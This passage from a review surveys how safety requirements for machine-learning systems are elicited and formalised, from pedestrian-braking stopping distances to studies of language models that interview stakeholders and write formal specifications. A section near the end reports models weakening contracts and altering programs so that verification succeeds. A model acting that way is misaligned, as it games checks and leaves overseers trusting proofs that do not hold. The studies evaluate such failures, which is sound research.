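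The distance for pedestrian braking comes from the physics of stopping:

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds travels 8.3 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 19.8 metres, so the car needs about 28 metres to stop. Other assumptions give very different answers:

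| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 7 m/s² (good grip) | 28 m |
| 70 km/h | 7 m/s² (good grip) | 37 m |
| 60 km/h | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 43 m |
| 60 km/h | 2 m/s² (ice) | 78 m |

A detection distance of 28 metres leaves no margin. If the camera takes ten images a second, the car moves 1.7 metres between images. If the detector misses the person in one image at 28 metres, the car hits them at about 17 km/h. If it misses five in a row, the impact speed is about 39 km/h. A team that wants to tolerate three missed images and stop 2 metres short needs to detect people from about 35 metres.

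If the detector misses 7 percent of images and the misses are independent, it will miss all five images in about one of every 600,000 sequences of five. But a dark coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause one in the next, so a team should set a limit on failures per encounter as well as per image.

### What experts must add to the formula

The formula does not account for who the pedestrians are. A child running at 10 km/h covers 4.7 metres in the time a car at 60 km/h takes to travel 28 metres, so to stop in time, the car has to react while the child is still about that far from its path. Some children will stop at the edge of the road, and braking for each of them would be a false alarm. People who study how children behave near traffic can estimate how often children stop there.

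Wheelchair users are lower to the ground than people on foot, do not move their legs as they travel, and may have someone pushing them. SMIRK's limit to upright poses excludes them, just as the dictionary definition of a pedestrian did.

At night, a requirement for the detector can become a limit on speed. If the headlights reveal a person in dark clothing at only 20 metres, a car with the same reaction time and brakes can stop in time only below about 49 km/h. The team could fit a better sensor, limit the speed or exclude night driving, but excluding night driving would mean not preventing most of the deaths that the function is meant to prevent.

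Experts also have to say for which groups of people misses are tolerable, because an average can hide a high miss rate in a small group. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its numerical targets in the final tests but missed partly hidden pedestrians in 22 percent of the images that showed them. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images showed such people, so these misses hardly affected the overall results.

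A team can use structured expert judgement when no measurements exist. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, but experts may still converge because they want to agree.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another approach, which gives more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge. The organisers first ask questions to which they already have the answers. Each expert gives ranges that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the ranges. An expert with nine outside is overconfident and gets little weight. Narrow ranges also earn credit, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. The method assumes that performance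 on the test questions carries over to the real ones. It suits questions of fact, such as how fast children run into roads, but not value judgements, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to save one life, because these have no known answers to test experts against.

### When goals conflict

Such a choice had large effects in SMIRK's tests. Within 80 metres, the network that rejects unfamiliar images reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased the number of images in which pedestrians were missed from 210 to 2,972. About half of the false detections were children whom the software had located imprecisely, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that braking for them would be appropriate. Over all distances, more than nine in ten of the additional misses were images of men. With both networks running, SMIRK missed 3.8 percent of images of men and 0.1 percent of images of women.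 The specification requires SMIRK to recognise people regardless of appearance but sets no limit on differences in miss rates, so it gives no basis for deciding whether this one is acceptable.

Aircraft collision avoidance has a similar conflict. A system that alerts pilots more readily can prevent more collisions, but it may alert them too often to be useful. The designers of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, had to decide how much weight to give each goal. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) addresses this problem by having experts choose between pairs of designs instead of stating weights. An algorithm then works out which weights would explain their choices. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) gives a full account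 of the method.

Suppose design A misses two pedestrians and causes one ghost braking, while design B misses one and causes five over the same distance. An expert who prefers B accepts four extra ghost brakings to avoid one miss. If the same expert prefers A to a design with one miss and 20 ghost brakings, they consider 19 extra too many. These two easy comparisons imply that the expert considers one miss as bad as between 4 and 19 ghost brakings.

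Real experts contradict themselves, so the method treats each answer as evidence that may be wrong:

P(expert prefers x to y) = Φ(w · (x − y) / s)

x and y are the two designs' scores on each goal, w is the set of weights, and s measures how erratic the answers are. Φ turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the designs are equally good and approaches 1 as x gets better. The algorithm starts from the designers' guess at w and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer. It then chooses the next pair of designs to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In tests with simulated experts who made mistakes, the algorithm worked far better than an older method that did only slightly better than random guessing.

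In a small trial with two goals, the designers had given safety a weight of 0.99 and nuisance alerts 0.01. An expert's choices implied weights of 0.508 and 0.492. The method first scales each measure against a target, so these weights do not mean that an unnecessary alert is as bad as a near collision. The full application had twelve measures. Aviation authorities, potential vendors and pilot associations compared five leading designs, and the weight on one measure they wanted to improve rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

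Later designs pleased the sponsors and did better on the measures the experts had complained about. Lepird warns that this is weak evidence, because the second round of optimisation began where the first had ended and would probably have improved the designs anyway. The project did not run a comparison without the experts' preferences. Lepird also withheld the names of the measures because the trade-offs were sensitive, so passengers and others outside the project cannot judge them.

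The algorithm looks for one set of weights for everybody, so it treats disagreement between pilots and vendors as error. Averaging the groups' answers is no better, because the result depends on which way round the question is asked. Suppose a pedestrians' association would accept 100 ghost brakings to prevent one miss, and a road haulage association would accept 5. The average is 52.5 ghost brakings per miss. If the groups are instead asked how many misses they would accept to prevent one ghost braking, the same opinions give answers of 0.01 and 0.2. The average is then 0.105, which is equivalent to about 9.5 ghost brakings per miss.

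Designers can instead guarantee each group a minimum level of protection and optimise the rest, but Lepird notes that it is often unclear where to set such limits. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme lists irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance as an open research problem.

### Human perception as the standard

One way to avoid defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels is to require that the software recognise whatever people recognise. Hu and colleagues made this testable by showing about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second and asking whether each contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had added frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes. People's accuracy fell significantly once frost passed 0.84 on a scale from 0 (no visible harm to the image) to 1. They therefore required the software to be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as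 on the originals.

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed the corresponding requirement for noise. Its estimated drop in accuracy was less than half a percentage point, but passing the test requires 95 percent confidence that there is no drop at all.

This gives developers a threshold based on evidence about people instead of a guess. However, it limits only the loss of accuracy, so a poor classifier can pass. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 meets the requirement even though it is right on only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. The thresholds also apply only to similar images. With another collection of lower-resolution pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61. For pedestrian braking, the main objection is that drivers see badly at night, and software that only had to match them could fail to detect the same pedestrians.

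### Turning the requirement into logic

Few domain experts can read temporal logic, and ordinary English is too ambiguous for a proof. FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, offers a compromise. Users write in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the circumstances in which a requirement applies, its trigger, its timing and the response:

In rural_mode when person_close the car shall within 1 second satisfy braking.

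*Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how the tool translates such sentences into temporal logic, explains their exact meaning in words and diagrams, and lets users try out the formula in a simulation. An expert can therefore check the meaning without reading the formula. A NASA slide gives an example of a question that an ordinary sentence leaves open: "Instantly, or within a time limit?"

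FRET can produce formulas about the past as well as the future, which helps with the "only if" half of SMIRK's requirement. The formula G (b → c) forbade the car to go on braking as it slowed down. A formula that refers to the previous moment avoids this:

G ((b ∧ ¬Y b) → c)

Y b means "the brakes were on at the previous moment", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore restricts only the moment when the brakes come on.

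FRET cannot determine whether "person_close" is true in a given image, but simple rules can expose a detector's mistakes. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes 243 logical rules for labelling road scenes, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. When researchers trained six video-recognition models without the rules, at least 89 percent of the predictions broke one or more rules. Some of the training data did too. Rules like these catch contradictions, but a detector that mistook every child for a cone could still satisfy them all.

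### Taking the requirements back to the experts

Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate the finished requirements. Domain experts can review the documents, or developers can simulate a system that meets the requirements and observe the results. In their safety-argument templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the questions of whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. FRET helps mainly with checking that they are well defined.

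SMIRK's team gave each reviewer a perspective based on their expertise, and used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remained. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8 and they have 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. It is too low when there are faults that neither reviewer is able to see, because those faults do not affect the overlap.

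Simulation can reveal problems with the requirements themselves. In 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always braked as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds, but it still hit two people. One had started 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 16 metres per second. With the reaction time and brakes assumed above, that car would need 26 metres to stop, so better detection could not have prevented the collision. In other scenarios the car stopped more than 30 metres short, because SMIRK always brakes as hard as it can. A traffic engineer might object to such hard braking on a busy road, though it does no harm on an empty one.

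*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for failures in simulation and using them to revise the requirements. The search of a simple braking system found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. For each failure, the team can change the system, refine the requirement or narrow the conditions in which it applies. Narrowing the conditions is reasonable for extreme fog, but it also makes it easy to stop counting a failure without fixing it, so it should require stakeholders' approval. The search varies only the factors that somebody has listed, so it will not test wheelchair users unless someone adds them.

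### What case reports can show

Teams have carried out these methods in published cases. Besides SMIRK and the AI Clinician, Paterson and colleagues mention a wildfire alert system whose developers followed AMLAS in full, starting from the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. They describe the published studies as some evidence that AMLAS is applicable, and say they are still evaluating how effective it is.

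Reports on these methods usually describe one team using one method on one system. Nobody has a complete list of the system's hazards, so nobody can calculate what share the team found. Readers also cannot tell whether a HAZOP workshop would have found more than STPA, or whether an afternoon's discussion among five well-chosen people would have done as well as either. A fair comparison would need several teams of similar ability to analyse the same system with different methods.

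Experience in use can at least reveal what an analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues report that a team used AMLAS to assure an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, but a hazard that nobody had identified during design emerged once the system was in use: the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to go back to its original hazard analysis.

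## Interview and survey studies of how requirements go wrong

Researchers have also asked practitioners what goes wrong when they establish requirements for learned systems. These studies cover more companies than the case reports do, but practitioners can only describe problems they noticed, and none of the studies counts the hazards that a team missed. Most of the studies are small. The largest set of interviews about safety-critical systems involved 19 people, and the one large survey of machine-learning practitioners was not limited to safety-critical work.

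### Experts who cannot say what they need

Experts often know how to do something without being able to explain it. This tacit knowledge was a problem for a Norwegian team whose AI system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2025) reports an 18-month study of the team, based on eight interviews with developers, observation of ten meetings and 73 hours spent observing clinicians. One clinician described the diagnosis as a "gut feeling" that comes from observing the child.

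The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need before trusting the system. The clinicians could not answer, even when shown mock-ups. The developers then showed them only the risk estimate for real infants. For the second infant the estimate was 1 percent, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what the model had seen. Later the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign, which they never put into words.

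This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay a suspicious stretch and judge it themselves. The developers had expected to need to explain the network's inner workings, but the clinicians never demanded this. The system put the eighth infant's risk at 76 percent, while the clinicians thought it was low. The graph led them to rewatch the video and carry out a further assessment. They kept their conclusion but decided to monitor the child more closely. The case is good evidence that observation can reveal a requirement that questions miss, but three clinicians and nine infants are too few to show whether the graph improves diagnosis.

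Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable view of interviews in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*. They compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and an online survey of 188 people at a German IT consulting company, all about personnel management software. Interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while the survey produced the most needs overall, with many repeats. But the study did not test observation, and a count of needs does not show whether people left out the most important one. Office staff can probably describe what they want from personnel software more easily than clinicians can describe a gut feeling, so the hospital study is the better guide for expert judgement.

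*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports an early 2022 survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries. About 56 percent said their projects used interviews to elicit requirements, and 37 percent said they used observation.

### Words that people read differently

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) report on the same group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish automotive industry. One interviewee had customers who asked for a system that would "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and had to break this down into something achievable. Another wanted to know how to tell whether a data set contained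 "enough variety of children". To measure that variety, a company has to decide which differences between children matter.

Vague wording also leads annotators to label a network's training images inconsistently. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that the same type of object would be labelled differently from one image to the next because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently. For example, annotators marking the vehicles in the car's own lane disagreed about which lane that was during a lane change. It was also not clear whether an unsure annotator should guess or mark the object as unclear. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, and pixel precision received none.

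Better wording would not remove all of this inconsistency. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a literature survey from the University of York (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time.

A numerical requirement does not settle what is good enough either. One of the Swedish interviewees asked whether a detector that found every pedestrian would be acceptable if half its detections were false. At Daimler Truck, engineers and researchers thought aloud as they worked through requirements for explainable systems. The preliminary results, reported in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), include vague requirements that nobody could measure.

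### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Interviewees may forget requirements or remember them as clearer than they were. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, reduced this problem by starting from project records. They studied 15 months of work on a classifier that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 proposals. The system is not safety-critical in the usual sense, but none of these studies reconstructs a safety-critical project in a comparable way.

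The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 records, including code changes, presentations and meeting notes. They arranged these into 17 episodes, such as when a government vocabulary became the standard for judging themes. They then interviewed five people from the delivery team and one from the government side, showing each three to five episodes to confirm, complete or correct. They did not count mere agreement with a leading question as confirmation.

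| Kind | Reconstructed | Written down at the time |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities such as speed or security | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept a result | 23 | 13 |
| How to evaluate the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The most important requirement was the list of themes, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. A draft passed through several hands and seemed nearly finished when someone responded, "that's not at all what I want". The team then adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. In an interview, the government director called it merely the best one available and complained that it was in the administration's language instead of the citizens'. No requirements document recorded the decision.

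Other requirements surfaced only when the parts had to work together. The product team expected three themes with a score for each but received one theme with three scores. The data scientists had developed the model on machines with graphics processors, which the production servers lacked. Of the 93 items the researchers could place in their timeline, 57 first appeared after the initial exploratory phase.

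The interviews strongly supported only three of the 13 episodes in the final version, so much of the account depends on the records. The first author, who conducted the interviews, was also an engineer on the team. Other researchers might have divided the requirements differently, so the share that was written down, 40 percent, is a rough figure.

In the survey by Alves and colleagues, only about 17 percent of respondents said that requirements were not documented at all. This is consistent with the Brazilian result, because a respondent whose team kept some requirements in a programming notebook would count as documenting them, even if most requirements were never written down. Unwritten requirements are a serious problem for safety-critical systems, because engineers can't verify a system against a requirement that only a colleague knows.

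### People who were not asked

Citizens write the proposals that the Brazilian classifier sorts, but Ferreira and colleagues, who did not interview any citizens, found no evidence that citizens helped define or judge the themes. Technical staff on the delivery team were the first to record each requirement about what the system must do and how well, though the researchers had no government records that might have shown otherwise.

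One exchange shows what an outsider can notice. When the interviewer showed the government director a table of results, the director asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" The director thought almost every proposal involves several policies and remembered discussing this before, but the team had limited the output to two themes for simplicity.

In healthcare, the experts are known but hard to reach. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram, and the other's product identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. The group agreed that clinicians should take part in safety work throughout, but accepted that they might only have time to do so at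 selected points. Respondents to the international survey also said that a lack of available domain experts was a main problem.

Checklists may not correct the omission. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that tools for responsible AI often treat end users as an afterthought.

### Requirements taken from the data at hand

Engineers normally write the requirements first and then collect suitable data. One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that this had become hard, and that the company was instead trying to derive high-level requirements from a database of recorded driving scenarios. Such requirements are realistic, but anything missing from the recordings is likely to be missing from the requirements too. Another interviewee mentioned animals, which are hard to find in driving data.

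One interviewee described the reverse, in which clients sent well-written accuracy requirements with data that made those requirements impossible to meet. In the international survey, 57 percent of respondents counted aligning requirements with data among the most difficult tasks. Only managing customers' expectations ranked higher, at 67 percent.

The two healthcare manufacturers obtained their data from partner organisations, and Laher and colleagues warn that such data may leave out patients who do not attend. Both manufacturers largely inferred safety from performance. One required an area under the curve above 0.80 and no missed cases associated with extreme events such as death. The area under the curve measures how well the software ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The other manufacturer found it hard to separate better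 performance from better safety, though it recognised that the safety of the whole system involves more than accuracy.

AMLAS prescribes deriving requirements for the learned component from safety requirements for the whole system, but neither manufacturer did this explicitly. A score of 0.80 across all patients could therefore hide many misses in one group, as SMIRK's overall results did.

Gaps in the guidance may be partly responsible. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that AMLAS and SACE, its companion for whole autonomous systems, give no detailed method for writing safety requirements for a learned component, no criteria for judging those requirements, and no methods for tracing them back to the system's requirements. Hawkins helped develop AMLAS, which makes the criticism more credible. The survey found partial remedies in the literature, such as structured labelling tools and specialised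 languages, but industry has not widely adopted them. It found only one framework with a benchmark for whether a data set covers the concepts that matter in its field.

### Requirements that change faster than their documents

For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about automotive perception systems between March and June 2025. They report 13 companies, but their participant list names 11. Requirements debt is the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which makes later work slower and more expensive.

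Debt builds up when engineers retrain a model or replace a sensor without updating the requirements and tests that depend on it. If a perception system that used to detect objects now also predicts where they will go, somebody has to specify how far ahead and how accurately it must predict. Otherwise, testers have nothing to test the new function against, and the documents describe an older system. Regulations and test programmes add to the work. One engineering manager said that manufacturers used to have to meet only the tests set by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, but that tests are now being adjusted for each country. A manufacturer then has to maintain several versions of the same requirement.

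The interviews are good evidence that requirements change quickly, but weaker evidence about debt. Many of the quoted interviewees talk about new sensors, methods or regulations, and the researchers themselves connect these changes to outdated documents. Their evidence that new computing hardware makes old verification results obsolete is a remark about a future move to quantum computing. They also asked specifically about evolving requirements, which would have encouraged people to talk about change. They did not measure the debt at any company and leave that to future research.

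The mammogram manufacturer checks its model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. Once the model is in use, it freezes and monitors the model, and a multidisciplinary team must approve any change that affects the safety of the wider system. Laher and colleagues point out that AMLAS has no stages after deployment and want it to cover monitoring and modification in more detail.

Practitioners disagree about how much they can specify in advance. One of the Swedish interviewees said it would be impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements, and expected to start with a rough set and learn the rest through real-world testing. Another expected requirements at the level of the car's functions to stay the same for 100 years while the technology changed. Both can be right, because the goal of not hitting pedestrians stays the same while the detection distances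 and error rates depend on the sensors and the model.

Saeeda and Abraham treat late changes mainly as a source of debt and suggest keeping a register of checks that need repeating, whereas Ferreira and colleagues regard experiments as a form of elicitation, because people who could not describe a useful category could reject a bad one when they saw it. Experiments are a sensible way to discover requirements if somebody records the results and repeats the affected checks. In safety-critical work, they must also be safe for the people involved. The Norwegian team, for example, showed clinicians the system's estimate for each infant only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.

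## Tests of AI systems that interview experts and write specifications

Experts have little time for interviews, projects leave out many of the people they affect, and many requirements are never written down. A language model might help with all three problems, because it can interview hundreds of people at once, keep a full transcript and translate what they said into formal logic. Researchers have tested both the interviewing and the translation, but in the interview tests students or other language models played the stakeholders.

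### How a language model conducts an interview

The developers instruct the model to act as an interviewer, and it produces a first question. After each answer from the stakeholder, software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model produces the next question. The interview continues until the model ends it or reaches a limit. Unless the developers supply a checklist, nothing tracks the remaining topics, so a fluent and friendly interview can end without a question about something important.

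Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested an interviewing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave one version three sentences of instructions and the other a detailed interview guide. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of three ski resorts. With the short instructions, the chatbot fully drew out 61 percent of the requirements and partly drew out another 13 percent. The version with the detailed guide did not find more, and it never obtained two of the salon's eight requirements.

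Participants judged that the chatbot made about as many interviewing mistakes, such as asking overlong questions, as trained students had made in an earlier study. Korn and colleagues do not report how many requirements those students drew out, so the trial does not show whether a person would have found more than the chatbot. The interviewees also had an easier task than most experts face, because each had just read a description of the business, and the researchers took their list of requirements from that same description. The Norwegian clinicians who recognised cerebral palsy by gut feeling had no such text to draw on.

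The chatbot also suggested requirements. With the short instructions, 15 percent of its questions introduced something new, such as a loyalty programme for the salon's customers. When one interviewee asked for help working out how customers should make a booking, the chatbot described a procedure. Suggestions can remind people of things they forgot, and human analysts make them too. In a safety project, however, a busy expert might agree to a detection distance the model had proposed, and later readers would assume it came from the expert's experience. A team could reduce this risk by recording who first mentioned each requirement.

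### Interviews with a simulated customer

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, replaced the interviewee with a second language model, which allowed many more interviews. Their test contains 101 descriptions of websites with 632 details left out on purpose. For example, a customer might ask for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, without saying what the reports should contain. The simulated customer knows the missing details but reveals them only when asked a relevant question.

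Seven models conducted interviews of up to 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32 percent of the missing details, and the others found between 8 and 19 percent. They found almost none of the details about visual style. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after about six turns, while GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 and still found only 13 percent. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but did not reliably find more. Newer models may do better.

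The simulated customer disclosed information at about the same points as the people interviewed in 33 earlier sessions. Those interviews covered the same salon and ski resorts as the LLMREI trial, in the same proportions, so the interviewees were probably students playing a part. If so, the study compared two kinds of simulated stakeholder. Real experts may volunteer their concerns, which would make the interviewer's job easier, but they also leave out what they do automatically.

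A store of interview experience improves the results considerably. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes OntoAgent, which works through a tree of topics. Experts supplied the top level (interaction, content and style). A language model filled in the lower levels from descriptions of other websites, adding sorting rules under "search", for example. Before each question, OntoAgent ranks the remaining topics by relevance to the conversation, and it drops any branch the customer doesn't need. The table compares it with other interviewers on the same 101 websites.

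| Interviewer | Missing details found | Style details found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with basic instructions | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, short instructions | 39% | 9% |
| Language model warned about common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 55% |

OntoAgent found between 55 and 68 percent with six other language models. In a small trial, six students played the salon owner and the resort manager and rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best interviewer.

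Part of the gain probably comes from how closely the tree matches the test. Its top-level topics are the same three categories the test uses to sort the missing details, and the websites used to build the tree come from a separate part of the same collection. A tree built from past hazard analyses of braking systems would reliably prompt questions about fog and glare, much as the CV-HAZOP checklist does. It would be less useful for a hazard that no earlier team had recorded. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in the ReqElicitGym study that websites may not represent safety-critical systems.

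### Turning a description into formulas

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues aim to automate formalisation by dividing the work among language models and a verification tool called UPPAAL. They tried this on three descriptions of robots that work with people, including a robot that delivers coffee.

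| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A language model lists the requirements in the text | It missed 28 of 71 |
| Filter | A language model removes requirements that the formal model cannot express | It classified 63 of 71 correctly |
| Translate | A language model writes the rest as formulas | It wrote 72 |
| Check syntax | UPPAAL tries to read each formula | It accepted 69 |
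| Check meaning | A language model judges whether each formula says the right thing | 56 of the 72 counted as right |

The researchers tested each stage on hand-written input, so mistakes at one stage could not affect the next. In use, mistakes would accumulate, and if those at each stage were independent, only about 44 percent of the requirements would survive extraction, filtering and translation. The extraction step often dropped conditions that matter for safety, such as how to detect a failure. In one scenario it overlooked the robot's battery and the person's fatigue. It also added plausible rules that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.

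The syntax check is reliable, because UPPAAL either accepts a formula or rejects it. The check on meaning is weaker. Only 25 formulas matched the hand-written ones exactly, and the other 31 counted as right because a language model judged them equivalent. The same Gemini model had written the formulas, so it may repeat its translation errors when judging them. It could also compare each formula with a hand-written answer, which a team using the system on a new project would not have.

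A small example shows why the check on meaning matters. Suppose the robot must always stay at least one metre from a person, and d is the distance between them in metres. The right formula is:

G (d ≥ 1)

A model might instead write:

F (d ≥ 1)

Without a time limit, F means "at some moment". The second formula is well formed, and if the robot starts five metres away, a tool can prove it immediately because it is true at the start. It remains true even if the robot then drives into the person. Tagliaferro and colleagues told their judge to look for this kind of confusion. A reader who knows the notation can spot it in a formula this short, but could more easily miss it among a dozen other conditions.

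### Specifications that copy a fault

If the software already exists, a language model can read the code as well as the requirement. The code helps the model write a specification that a tool can prove, but the code may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 1,403 short programs from programming contests, 903 of them faulty, without saying which. A faulty program should fail verification against a correct specification.

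The table illustrates the study's categories with an invented example, a program that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. The last column gives the study's counts for faulty programs across all three models.

| Category | Example of a specification | Does the faulty program pass? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The result is one of the inputs and at least as large as both | No | 676 |
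| Wrong | The result is the sum of the inputs | No | 368 |
| Misled by the code | The result is the first input | Yes | 111 |
| Too weak | The result is one of the inputs | Yes | 74 |

In another 979 attempts the specification was not well formed, and 501 fell outside these categories, mostly because the automatic checks could not settle them. Overall, the models wrote a demonstrably correct specification in about a quarter of their 2,709 attempts.

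A successful proof was weak evidence that the program was right. Faulty programs passed 185 times and correct ones 277 times, so 40 percent of passes went to faulty programs. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 21 percent did. Nearly two-thirds of the programs in the collection were faulty, and both percentages would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of faulty programs.

Scoring models by how often a proof succeeds can also favour less useful specifications. One requirement defined a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program calculated the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the tool completed the proof at once. Given the requirement as well, it wrote out the step-by-step definition, and the tool could not complete the proof. The second specification is more useful because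 it states the requirement independently of the code. Across all the correct programs, the models obtained a proof in 23 percent of attempts with the code alone and in 18 percent with both the code and the requirement.

Wang and colleagues returned the tool's error messages to the models for revision and added a separate step for analysing the requirement. With both changes, the share of correct specifications for faulty programs rose from 25 to 29 percent, though repeated revision did not help GPT-5.5. HoarePrompt, a method that has the model reason about the program in ordinary language, was better than proof at recognising correct programs. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 88 percent of the correct programs and 6 percent of the faulty ones in a subset of the collection. Proof accepted 25 percent of the correct programs and 4 percent of the faulty ones in the full collection.

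These results may understate what the models can do, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 also wrote 303 of the unclassified specifications, many of them complex. If all 303 were correct, its share of correct specifications would rise from 26 to 60 percent. But contest problems are more precise than most industrial requirements, so models may do worse on industrial work.

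### Letting people write the contract

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested a different division of labour on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verification tool that needs many notes to guide the proof and a contract for each function stating what must hold before and after the function runs. In one version of the task, the models had to work out the contract from ordinary language, while in two others the researchers supplied a formal contract.

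Three models from 2024 and 2025 produced 2,727 outputs, of which 31 percent passed verification. The models weakened 116 contracts, and 114 of these came from the ordinary-language version. They also altered the program in 9 percent of outputs, sometimes by adding or deleting a condition. A proof about an altered program does not apply to the original. Most of the failed proofs the researchers analysed involved mistakes about VeriFast's rules, and newer models may make these mistakes less often.

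This suggests that people should approve the formal contract and lock it, along with the code, before a model writes the notes. The tool will reject notes that do not support a valid proof, but it cannot detect a contract that is too weak. The drawback, as Fan and colleagues point out, is that some programs cannot pass verification until somebody strengthens the contract or changes the code. In those cases the model could propose the change and a person could decide whether to accept it.

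### More rules, and more to read

A project on household robots provides good evidence for machine drafting. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft kitchen-safety rules in logic from safety documents and cite the exact sentences behind each rule. A human expert then accepted, rejected or corrected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days. Of the hazards covered, 16 percent involved food safety and 12 percent involved chemicals, two categories missing from the existing test set for such robots. In simulated tests, the robot's planner took no hazardous actions with both these rules and a hand-written set, but it took some with either set alone.

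The drafts widened coverage and saved time. But one expert working two eight-hour days would have had only about ten minutes per rule to compare the source with the formula and decide whether the rule was right. Citations make that comparison easier, though they do not help the expert notice a hazard that the documents omit. Wu and colleagues warn that the word "verifiable" may create a false sense of security.

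Reviewers' opinions of a specification are a poor guide to its correctness. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their tool of the same name with others that write specifications from code, measuring correctness and coverage on 50 programs. Seventeen students trained in the specification language then rated specifications for 14 functions from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them.

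| Written by | Statements that were correct | Coverage of the hand-written specification | Rating for clarity | Rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reference | Reference | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% | 1.61 | 1.62 |

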